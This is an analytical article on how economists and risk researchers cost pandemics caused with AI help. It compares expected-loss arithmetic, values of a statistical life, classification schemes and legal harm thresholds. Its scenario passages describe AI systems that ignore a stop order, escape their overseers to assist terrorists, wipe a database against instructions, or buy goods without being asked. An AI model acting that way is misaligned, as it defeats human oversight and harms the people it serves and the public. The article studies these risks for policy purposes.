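# Economic Models of AI-Enabled Engineered Pandemics

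## What is being costed, and how loss is measured

Economists, risk analysts and AI safety researchers have begun to estimate the monetary cost of a pandemic that an advanced AI system helped to cause, either because someone used the system to do harm or because it acted outside human control. Their estimates vary widely, and two from 2025 differ by a factor of 1,200. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) puts the damage from one AI-caused pandemic at about $120 trillion, slightly more than the world produces in a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the risk that future AI systems might add at about $100 billion a year.

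Much of that gap comes from how the two studies measure loss, rather than from biology or AI. The $120 trillion is the loss if the pandemic happens, and Stix and colleagues do not say how likely it is. The $100 billion is an average over many years, nearly all of them without such a pandemic. The monetary values the two studies assign to a death also differ by a factor of more than 100. Comparing the figures therefore requires working out what each one includes.

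### The event

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide epidemic whose pathogen was deliberately made or modified by people or AI systems. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic by terrorism, as Righetti notes, so analysts mostly take their death tolls from natural pandemics, which vary enormously. *Understanding the Economics of Microbial Threats* (2018), a National Academies workshop record, gives about 285,000 deaths worldwide for the 2009 influenza pandemic and 50 million for that of 1918. The world might also be less prepared for an engineered pathogen. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that COVID-19 overwhelmed governments even though they had long known about coronaviruses and had vaccine infrastructure in place.

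Dangerous work with pathogens has so far required scarce expertise, and very few of the people who have it want to kill strangers. The main worry about AI is that it could spread that expertise to more of the people who do. Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, would not require a malicious human. Experts disagree about how seriously to take either possibility, and some consider the whole discussion speculative. The companies that build the systems say they take the risks seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two other AI executives signed an open letter in June 2026 that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and asked for more safeguards. The letter doesn't give a probability.

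### Probability times severity

One identity connects the two kinds of figure:

expected annual loss = yearly probability × severity

Severity here means the size of the harm if the event happens, in deaths or in money. Take an invented pandemic with a 1% chance of happening in any year and a toll of 1 million deaths, and value each death at $10 million, a round version of the figure that US agencies use. Then:

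- severity = 1 million deaths × $10 million = $10 trillion
- expected annual deaths = 1% × 1 million = 10,000
- expected annual loss = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

(The match with Righetti's figure is an accident of round numbers. His probabilities and death tolls are different.)

If a pandemic causes a $10 trillion loss in one year out of 100, on average, and the other years have no loss, the average annual loss is $100 billion. Both figures are correct, and which one is useful depends on the decision. A finance ministry needs the $10 trillion figure to judge whether the state could survive the bad year, while a regulator needs the $100 billion figure to judge what a safeguard is worth per year.

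When several pandemics are possible, the analyst multiplies the severity of each by its probability and adds the results. Suppose there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of a separate pandemic that kills 100 million people. At $10 million per death, its severity is $1,000 trillion and its expected annual loss is $1 trillion. That is ten times the expected loss from the smaller pandemic, even though the larger one is a tenth as likely. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when very large events are common enough to dominate the average in this way.

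The probability also needs a time span. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a 1% yearly chance becomes 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a century. Forecasters often give only the long-run number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which specialists gave a 4% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 0.85%. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, those come to roughly 0.05% and 0.01% a year. The paper then applies the identity to deaths alone, multiplying the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by the chance that a given person dies if one occurs, to get a yearly risk of death per person.

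### What goes into severity

Output loss is the value of goods and services not produced because of the event. Economists usually measure it as forecast GDP minus actual GDP. Illness and death among workers account for only part of it. Anas El Turabi, a health policy researcher who spoke at the National Academies workshop, distinguished the biological response to an outbreak from the social response, in which travellers stay away, companies withdraw investments and governments impose restrictions. He called the social response the forgotten dimension of outbreak economics.

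His two examples show that output loss can be only loosely related to deaths. The West African Ebola epidemic killed 11,316 people and cost about $3 billion in the short term. The Zika epidemic in Latin America had 15 attributed deaths during the official emergency and cost $7 billion to $18 billion, with lifetime care for affected children perhaps adding another $11 billion. A model that scaled economic damage from deaths alone would have wrongly ranked Ebola as the more costly epidemic.

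Medical and response costs are what hospitals, households and governments spend on treatment, testing, vaccines and containment. A GDP shortfall does not capture them, because hospital care counts as production and can raise GDP while other output falls. *Containment efficiency and control strategies for the Corona pandemic costs* (2020) puts lost working time and hospital care together at 0.14 of GDP per head for each person infected. An epidemic reaching half the population would therefore cost about 7% of a year's GDP, excluding the value of lives lost. Lost working time also reduces output, so adding that 7% to a full GDP shortfall would count it twice.

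Nonfatal illness can be assigned a value beyond hospital costs. *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality* (2021), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), distinguishes a value per statistical case of illness from the value attached to a death. Many pandemic estimates leave out survivors' suffering and so understate the total loss by the value of that suffering.

### The value of a statistical life

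Deaths are usually the largest cost, and economists price them with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death avoided. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL would then be $10 million. The agency has considered dropping the term because it can be misread as the amount someone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

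Hardly anybody buys risk reductions directly, so economists look for places where people trade safety for money without quite saying so. The main one is the labour market. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more. Then 10,000 workers in the riskier job receive $10 million between them for one expected death:

VSL = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

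Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical methods to isolate the part of the wage that pays for danger. They must also assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) shows how much judgement this takes. The department found 15 suitable wage studies, discarded six, and averaged the other nine to get $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. It judged the estimates from two of the discarded studies, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, implausibly high.

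The figure of about $10 million is therefore a convention supported by evidence, but it is slightly out of date. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million, adjusted for prices and incomes, for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists also dispute whether a US value should be used in a worldwide estimate.

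A deeper difficulty for pandemics is that a constant VSL is not appropriate for much larger risks, as the department's own 2016 guidance states. The method assumes that a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to avoid five times that risk. This fails once the payment takes up a large share of the person's income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), gives an example close to that limit. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, while US output per head is around $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The invented pandemic with 100 million deaths has the same problem. Its $1,000 trillion loss is about twice the world's total wealth, which Stix and colleagues take to be $487 trillion, so no population could pay it. The figure still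 indicates that the event would be dreadful, but it is no longer an amount that people would actually pay.

The choice of value per death can also make a definition's thresholds inconsistent. Axios reports that one group of researchers defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. At $10 million per death, 10,000 deaths amount to $100 billion, so the damage threshold is a hundred times lower than the death threshold, unless "damage" excludes deaths.

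### Counting the same death twice

When US agencies first valued lives in the 1960s and 1970s, they used the victim's expected earnings to measure the output society would lose. They later switched to willingness to pay, because families do not value their members mainly for their wages. Some people still think the value of a statistical life (VSL) equals the economic loss from one death, which the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, lists as a common misunderstanding.

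Some analysts still deliberately use earnings to value deaths. *Discrete Stochastic Optimization for Public Health Interventions with Constraints* (2022) values influenza deaths by the present value of future earnings, on the ground that this better represents the economic loss to society. That choice is defensible, but adding earnings to a VSL is much harder to defend, because the VSL already includes them. A worker who asks for extra pay to do a dangerous job is considering, among other things, the years of income she could lose and what she would have done with the money.

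Suppose each victim of the invented pandemic would have earned another $1 million. Lost earnings then total $1 trillion, and an analyst who adds them to the $10 trillion of VSL reports $11 trillion. Most of the added $1 trillion is double-counted, because the VSL already reflects the income people would lose by dying. The exception is the part that would have gone to other people through taxes, which people have little reason to count when they decide what their own safety is worth. The same error is harder to spot when the lost earnings are part of a GDP forecast. A fall in GDP includes the missing work of both the dead and the survivors who stayed at home or lost their jobs. The VSL already covers the dead's missing work but not the survivors', so a careful total adds only the survivors' share of the output loss to the VSL, along with medical and response costs.

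### Later losses, and the part due to AI

Discounting converts future losses into their present value. People generally prefer a dollar now to a dollar later, and money invested today grows, so economists divide a loss *t* years away by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. They do this for lives as well as for buildings. EPA (2025), for example, tells analysts to discount the benefits of future reductions in mortality risk. The discount reduces the sum that people would pay today for the later safety. The rate matters a lot over long periods. A loss of $10 trillion thirty years from now counts as about $4.1 trillion today at 3%, and about $1.3 trillion at 7%. In comments on the federal guidance for such analyses, the economist W. Kip Viscusi recommends that agencies report results at several rates, including 3%.

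Discounting also lets a yearly figure be compared with a lump sum. An expected loss of $100 billion a year for twenty years adds up to $2 trillion undiscounted, or a present value of about $1.5 trillion at a 3% discount rate.

Then there is the question of how much of the loss AI is responsible for. Total risk is the expected loss from engineered pandemics with AI in the world. Added risk is the part that would be absent without AI:

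added annual loss = (probability × severity with AI) − (probability × severity without AI)

If the invented pandemic would have a 0.2% yearly chance without AI and has a 1% chance with it, the total expected loss is $100 billion a year and the added loss is $80 billion. Righetti's $100 billion is also an added loss, covering 12,000 of the 14,000 deaths a year that he would expect once AI systems had passed certain capability thresholds. In the invented example, a safeguard that made AI systems useless to attackers could save at most $80 billion a year, whereas better vaccines could reduce the full $100 billion. If AI also speeds up vaccine development, a pandemic would be less severe with AI than without it, and the added loss could in principle be negative.

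### Five approaches

Researchers have combined these elements in five ways. Stix and colleagues take a written scenario, assume a death toll and multiply it by a value per death. Macroeconomists join a model of an epidemic to a model of the economy and estimate how far GDP would fall. Righetti multiplies a chain of probabilities, from the number of people who might attempt an attack to the likely deaths, to reach an expected loss per year. Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to reduce the risk. In the fifth approach, which comes from insurance, underwriters read detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes and assign each one a likelihood and a cost.

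## How AI-enabled biological catastrophe is classified as a risk

Analysts first have to decide which events to count. An AI-enabled biological catastrophe is mass harm from a biological agent to which an AI system made a material contribution. This could involve an attack, a laboratory accident, or an AI system acting on its own. Some researchers classify these events by cause and others by outcome, while AI companies mostly classify them by what a system can do. The same pandemic can fall into a different category under each scheme, so two estimates with similar titles may cover different events, or may both count the same one.

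### Cause, outcome and capability

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible. They place biological weapons under misuse, which covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. Misalignment covers AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and would include most loss-of-control scenarios. Systemic risk covers harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society, without any one actor wanting it. Accidents have no category of their own because Grey and Segerie treat them as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely or more severe.

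Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm was intended, whether its source was a human or an AI system, and whether the system succeeded at something dangerous or failed at something useful. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as intentional, human and competent, and lists loss of control as a separate risk.

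Both schemes work well for a lone attacker with a helpful chatbot but are less suited to mixed cases. Suppose investigators have established how the previous section's hypothetical pandemic, which killed 1 million people, came about. A small group wanted to cause an outbreak and used an AI system to help. Partway through, the group became afraid and told the system to stop, but it continued, and the pandemic followed.

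An analyst who classifies risks by cause could call this case misuse, since people set out to do harm, or loss of control, since they could no longer stop the system. Grey and Segerie accept that such cases are common, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Classifying by outcome is easier, because the result was an engineered pandemic whatever led to it. Classifying by capability puts the case in two categories, because the system gave expert help with biology and acted without supervision.

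The choice changes the numbers. The invented pandemic has a 1% yearly chance and a severity of $10 trillion. Suppose the 1% breaks down as follows (these figures are invented too):

| How the pandemic comes about | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Attackers succeed who would have succeeded without AI | 0.2% |
| Attackers succeed because an AI system helped them | 0.5% |
| Researchers using AI make the pathogen and release it by accident | 0.1% |
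| An AI system causes it with no human attacker | 0.1% |
| Attackers begin it with an AI system and then lose control of the system | 0.1% |

A study of engineered pandemics counts every row and reports an expected loss of $100 billion a year. A study of AI misuse counts the second and last rows, which total 0.6%, and reports $60 billion. A study of loss of control counts the last two rows and reports $20 billion, and a study of accidents reports $10 billion. The last three estimates add up to $90 billion, but the true expected loss that depends on AI is 0.8% of $10 trillion, or $80 billion. The sum is too high because the misuse and loss-of-control studies both count the mixed case in the last row.

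Remedies also depend on the classification. For intentional harm, Chin lists measures such as customer identity checks, detection of malicious use and stronger model security. For unintentional harm, Chin lists accountability rules and analysis of past failures. If customer checks halved the number of AI-assisted attacks, their estimated benefit would be $30 billion a year in the misuse study but only $5 billion in the loss-of-control study, which would include only the mixed cases they prevented.

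Sorting risks by cause undervalues vaccines and other general preparations the most, because they help whatever the cause. If they halved the death toll, they would be worth $50 billion a year in the study of engineered pandemics, $30 billion in the misuse study and $10 billion in the loss-of-control study. A vaccine programme that cost $40 billion a year would therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the first study and fail in the other two, even though the vaccine and the pandemic were the same. This is a strong reason to use outcome categories for public health decisions. Cause categories are still useful for designing safeguards, since a customer check and an off-switch address different failures.

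Capability categories come mainly from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, and Chin notes that such frameworks generally require the developer to test for certain capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has settled on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as its three areas of concern. The remedy under this approach is to test a system before release and add safeguards once its capabilities pass a set level. One advantage is that a developer can test for a capability today, whereas nobody can observe the yearly chance of a pandemic that has never happened.

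A probability can be conditional on a capability level, as in Righetti's estimate, which applies only once AI systems have passed certain levels. To estimate that probability, an analyst still has to work out how many people would try to use the capability and how often they would succeed. Capabilities also overlap. In the invented example, biological capability plausibly matters in all four rows that involve AI, while autonomy matters in two of them, so separate estimates for the two capabilities would again count some pandemics twice.

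Chin describes the reach of CBRN risks as internalised, by which Chin means that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity. That might suit a chemical accident at a plant, but it is hard to accept for a pandemic, in which nearly all the victims are strangers to whoever caused it. In economic terms, their losses are an external cost. The label matters because Chin reserves extra remedies, such as impact assessments and incentives that make actors bear the costs they impose, for risks with external reach.

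### Apollo Research's classification

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, combined two of these schemes in their November 2025 report. They selected events by cause, keeping only loss of control, and then sorted what was left by outcome. They began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters:

1. The work had to contain a scenario, meaning either a detailed story of how an outcome came about or a detailed argument for how an AI system could bring it about.
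2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios passed.
3. The outcome had to be concrete enough for the authors to estimate its economic impact. Twelve passed.

The second filter was loose, because a scenario had to satisfy only the broadest of the four definitions. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Read literally, the EU wording covers a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, while the report's wording excludes that case because the user easily regained control.

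Of the twelve concrete scenarios, four end in human extinction, two are engineered pandemics and two are disruptions of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, an economic disruption, a cyber incident and a case of mass manipulation. These counts show which scenarios authors have described in enough detail to cost, not how likely each type is. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to cost because the outcome is clear-cut.

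The count of two pandemics also depends on the sorting rule. In one of the four extinction scenarios, by Kokotajlo and others, an AI system kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Stix and colleagues classify it as extinction because they sort by final outcome. Counting every biological catastrophe in the set would give at least three.

The two scenarios labeled as pandemics have different causes. In one, from a 2025 work by Bengio and others, an AI system prepares and carries out the attack by itself. In the other, from a 2024 work by Barnett and Gillen, an AI system escapes its overseers, then manipulates and helps terrorist groups. This is a mixed case, much like the invented one, and a study of misuse could equally well include it.

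Stix and colleagues then divide loss of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Besides the wiped database, they give the example of an AI agent that bought goods online when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment remains possible. Strict loss of control causes the most severe and permanent harm possible, and the main example is human extinction. Eight of the twelve scenarios are bounded and the other four are strict.

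Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. They based it on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies listed the kinds of incident that most threaten the country. For earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and several other hazards, the assessment counted an incident as a national-level event if it caused at least $100 million in direct economic losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues used the higher figure, adjusted for inflation. They could find no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe, so they placed the upper boundary of bounded loss of control near $550 trillion for illustration.

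Bounded loss of control therefore covers losses that differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. Both engineered pandemics fall in this category. The authors assume that one costs about as much as COVID-19, at $14.4 trillion, and that the other kills a quarter to a third of humanity, or slightly more, at $120 trillion. A finance ministry that knew only that a pandemic was "bounded" would know very little about its cost. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact, and they expect further research to divide the middle category.

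A threshold in dollars also makes the classification depend on the value assigned to a death. Stix and colleagues price each death in the larger pandemic at $50,000. At that price, an incident that did no other damage would need 28,000 deaths to reach $1.4 billion. At the $10 million that US agencies roughly use, 140 deaths would be enough. An outbreak that killed 1,000 people could thus be classified as a deviation or a national-level event depending on the value chosen. This is an odd property for a scale that policymakers might use to decide how seriously to treat an incident.

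### One money figure for two things

The grading rests on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. (Interrupting the harm means catching the dominoes mid-fall, the authors explain, and does not include standing them up again.)

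Stix and colleagues use economic impact to represent both severity and persistence. For severity, they argue that disasters which hurt more people more badly tend to cost more, citing studies of pandemics, wars, blackouts and hurricanes. For persistence, they argue that harm which is hard to interrupt lasts longer, and that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions tend to cost more. Both claims are reasonable as statements about averages.

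The difficulty is that they then enter the same dollar figure twice. They convert it to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this scale the $1.4 billion line scores 62, the COVID-sized pandemic 89 and the larger one 96. Severity and persistence are calculated from the same input with the same formula, so every scenario scores the same on both. The points on the paper's graph therefore all lie on one diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. The logarithm also makes big differences look small, since the 7 points between the two pandemics represent a more than eightfold difference in dollars.

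A pathogen might kill 10 million people in six months and then die out. An AI system might remain in computer networks for a decade despite every attempt to remove it, and cost $1 billion a year. The pathogen is more severe and the AI system far more persistent, yet the pathogen would score higher on both measures, even if each death is valued at only $50,000.

The paper acknowledges that its graph is experimental and its units are arbitrary. It uses a single figure because the scenarios rarely give enough detail about persistence to estimate its cost separately. It concedes that the two measures are not equivalent in every case, but considers them nearly so for the twelve scenarios plotted. It also acknowledges that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy for severity. It suggests scoring each affected person's loss of health between 0 and 1, or measuring wellbeing directly, but leaves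 both alternatives to later research.

The figures for the least costly scenario are also slightly inconsistent. The text accompanying the graph puts it at $30 billion, but the appendix includes one scenario at $3 billion and another at about $6.3 billion a year. Both are still above the $1.4 billion line. Because no scenario falls below that line, the paper concludes that researchers do not regard smaller incidents as loss of control. That inference seems weak, since there are only twelve scenarios, all from a literature about advanced AI and its dangers, and people who write disaster scenarios rarely describe small disasters.

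### Thresholds of harm in law

Legislators have set much lower thresholds than those in the research literature. California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The legislature had passed a stricter bill a year before the signing, but Newsom vetoed it.

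The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a disaster above a certain size. The disaster must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

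- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

This definition uses all three ways of classifying risks. Casualties are an outcome, expert-level help is a capability, and evading control is a cause. The hypothetical pandemic would meet at least two of these criteria, and only one is required, so the definition covers this mixed case, which was hard to classify under the causal schemes.

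SB 53 also contains a rough version of added risk. It excludes harm from information already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. But if the model did materially contribute, the law counts the whole loss, whereas an economist who thought that AI accounted for 80% of the risk would count only 80% of the loss.

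The cause of an incident also affects whether developers must report it. In California, they must report loss of control of a model if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model's help with a weapon appears to become reportable only when the harm reaches the catastrophic level, or when some other ground applies, such as a theft of the model that leads to an injury. California will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from 2027. Small incidents of lost control should be far more likely to appear in them than small incidents of misuse, which would skew estimates of how often each occurs.

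New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the same numbers, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments containing this definition in March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice describes the scale of systemic risks without using numbers. It lists four such risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Stix and colleagues report that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on a model. The invented pandemic would fall under both CBRN and loss of control.

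| Definition | People | Money | Money ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding share values | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | $10 million |
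| EU Code of Practice, systemic risk | No number | No number | None |
| Stix and colleagues, lower line | No number | About $1.4 billion in economic impact | None |

Researchers reserve the word "catastrophic" for far larger events than the Californian law does. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is one that could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population, though many of those affected would survive. A tenth is about 800 million people, which is 16 million times the number in the law. Readers therefore need to know which definition a survey uses to interpret its expert estimates of the chance of an AI "catastrophe".

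Whether a pandemic qualifies under these laws depends almost entirely on the number of casualties. Pandemics destroy little property, and their economic damage is mostly lost output. Both laws extend "property" to intangible property, but it is doubtful that lost output counts as damage to or loss of property. An AI-assisted outbreak that killed 30 people, seriously injured nobody else and cost $5 billion in cancelled travel could well fall below both thresholds.

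### Whether the laws put a price on life

California classifies an incident as catastrophic if it causes 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Dividing the dollar threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million, but this may not be the value California places on a life. The same calculation for the original New York text gives $10 million, which is close to the figure US agencies use for the value of a life. This match seems to suggest that someone used the calculation to set New York's thresholds.

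The history of the two bills makes it unlikely that the ratio of dollars to people in their thresholds is a valuation of life. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 lists thresholds of more than 100 people and $1 billion. A later Assembly analysis, written just after further amendments, lists 50 people and the same sum. New York's RAISE bill also went from 100 people to 50 when it was amended, while the sum stayed at $1 billion. If the ratio were a valuation, both legislatures would have doubled the value of a life. New York's change has a simpler explanation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments aligned the bill with California's law because the governor had complained that it was too vague.

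The structure of the test also suggests that the thresholds do not put a price on life. Both laws count a serious injury the same as a death, whereas an economist would price them differently. Both also join the two thresholds with "or", while a valuation would add the losses together. At $20 million per death, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would come to $1.7 billion, yet it would cross neither threshold. SB 53 requires a yearly review of several definitions, such as which models and developers it covers, but not of the $1 billion figure. US agencies keep updating the VSL they use, but the figure in SB 53 will stay fixed until California's legislature changes it, so inflation will slowly lower the supposed price of a life in real terms.

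Legislators most likely wanted two separate thresholds, one for incidents that hurt many people and one for incidents that destroy a lot of property, and chose a round number for each. Other definitions show that the ratio between such thresholds is an unreliable estimate of the value of a life. The definition in the previous section that pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion in damage implies $100,000 per death, which is 1/200 of the California ratio. It is hard to believe that the people who wrote it valued lives 200 times less. Analysts who need a value per death should take it from a study designed to measure one.

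## Pricing a scenario by its deaths

The simplest of the five approaches multiplies a scenario's assumed deaths by a value per death. It needs no model of how a disease spreads or how an economy responds, so an analyst can finish the calculation in an afternoon. Readers can see every assumption and replace the ones they disagree with. The method also allows comparisons between very different disasters. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, used it in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) to compare asteroid strikes with bioterrorism, and Stix and colleagues took their value per death from him.

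People who favour such calculations do not claim that they are precise. A lecture on human extinction from the Australian Treasury (2026) argues that economists who abandoned cost-benefit analysis because they could not specify a probability would give up a disciplined way to consider how large the loss would be. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) is scathing about many of Posner's numbers but accepts that even very rough figures impose a "salutary discipline", because they make people ask what an activity is worth and what it puts at risk.

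### Apollo Research's two calculations

Stix and colleagues took their larger pandemic from a work by Bengio and others, most likely *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In the passage they costed, deploying a vaccine takes months or years, perhaps mostly because of clinical trials and manufacturing. During that time "a significant number of people could die", but the passage doesn't give a death toll.

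Stix and colleagues supplied one as follows:

1. They assumed that the pandemic would be about as deadly as the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans.
2. They chose two death rates, 25% and 35%, and applied them to a world population of 8 billion. That gives 2 billion and 2.8 billion deaths.
3. They valued each death at $50,000, which gives $100 trillion and $140 trillion.
4. They averaged the two results to get $120 trillion.

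They describe both death rates as on the lower end of the Black Death's, although 25% is below the 30% to 60% range they cite. That range would give $120 trillion to $240 trillion, so their central estimate is at the very bottom of it. They do not examine whether a modern pandemic could be that deadly.

The smaller pandemic comes from Barnett and Gillen's 2024 scenario, which ends with the attack "throwing the world into chaos". The passage gives neither a death toll nor a duration. Stix and colleagues took this to mean a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and looked up published estimates of what COVID-19 had cost. One was $13.8 trillion for the period up to 2024 and another was $15 trillion, which gives an average of $14.4 trillion.

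| | Larger pandemic | Smaller pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| What the scenario says about the harm | A "significant number" of people could die | The world is in chaos |
| Analogy added by Stix and colleagues | Black Death | COVID-19 |
| Deaths added | 2 billion to 2.8 billion | None |
| Value per death added | $50,000 | None |
| Published cost estimates added | None | $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion |
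| Probability | None | None |
| Result | $120 trillion | $14.4 trillion |

Nearly everything in the table comes from the costing rather than the scenarios. The first result is a price for the lives lost, while the second is the economic cost of a past pandemic. At $50,000 per death, a pandemic would have to kill 288 million people, many times the toll of COVID-19, to reach $14.4 trillion.

### Posner's $50,000

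Posner began with an ordinary VSL. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, another review of the book, explains that Posner relied on a 2003 survey of the evidence by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, which put the median for a prime-aged American worker at about $7 million. Posner gave two main reasons for using a lower figure.

The first was income. Most of the studies came from wealthy countries, and poorer people accept less money to bear a risk. For one disaster that would kill people all over the world, Posner used $2 million per life.

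His second reason was that people hardly care about very small risks. Suppose someone would accept $7,000 to bear a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is about 167 times as dangerous, but hardly anyone would play it for 167 times the money, or about $1.2 million. The price of risk therefore rises faster than the risk when the risk is large. Posner argued that the price also falls faster than the risk when the risk is tiny. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thought people have so much trouble grasping minuscule probabilities that they would ignore them and ask for no compensation. For risks below 1 in a million, he cut the value of a life to $50,000.

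Lowering the value of a life from $7 million to $2 million divides it by 3.5, and lowering it from $2 million to $50,000 divides it by another 40. Most of the reduction therefore depends on the argument about tiny risks, which is the weaker of the two arguments. At $2 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $2 to each person. Posner claims it should be worth about five cents.

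Parson finds none of the arguments for a lower value per life at very small risks "remotely persuasive". Studies of wages and safety purchases do not cover such small risks, but that is no evidence that the value falls. People do neglect some small risks, but they tend to overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and a pandemic caused by an AI system is plausibly all three. The standard models that explain the Russian roulette example also imply a constant value per life for every risk below about 1 in 1,000. The philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's argument "bizarre", although the Crimson's reviewer found it rather intuitive. Parson's position is stronger, because if people cannot grasp a small probability, that is a reason to distrust the prices they put on it, and it is hard to see why it should make their lives worth less.

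Posner had a particular use for the low figure. He wanted a lower bound on the cost of human extinction, so he took the 6 billion people then alive, doubled the number as a crude allowance for future generations, and multiplied by $50,000 to get $600 trillion. He then compared that loss with what governments were spending to prevent it:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the event happens

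Spending on assessing and avoiding the asteroid threat was about $4 million a year. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives an implied annual probability of roughly 1 in 150 million, and if the true chance of an extinction-level strike is much higher, the world is spending too little. A low value per life raises the implied probability and makes it harder to conclude that spending is too low, so if the conclusion holds at $50,000 per life, it also holds at any larger value. A deliberately low figure suits that argument, but it is a poor choice for a central estimate of a pandemic's cost.

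Posner himself used more than $50,000 per life for events like the larger pandemic. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000, he used $2 million per life and arrived at $3,000 trillion. For a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, he used $7 million per life, or $700 trillion in total, which he then raised to $1,000 trillion. Parson says the increase was for collateral harms, while Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report of a talk Posner gave about the book, says it was for pain and suffering. Posner's engineered pandemic costs eight times as much as the one in Stix and colleagues' report, with 1/24 as many deaths.

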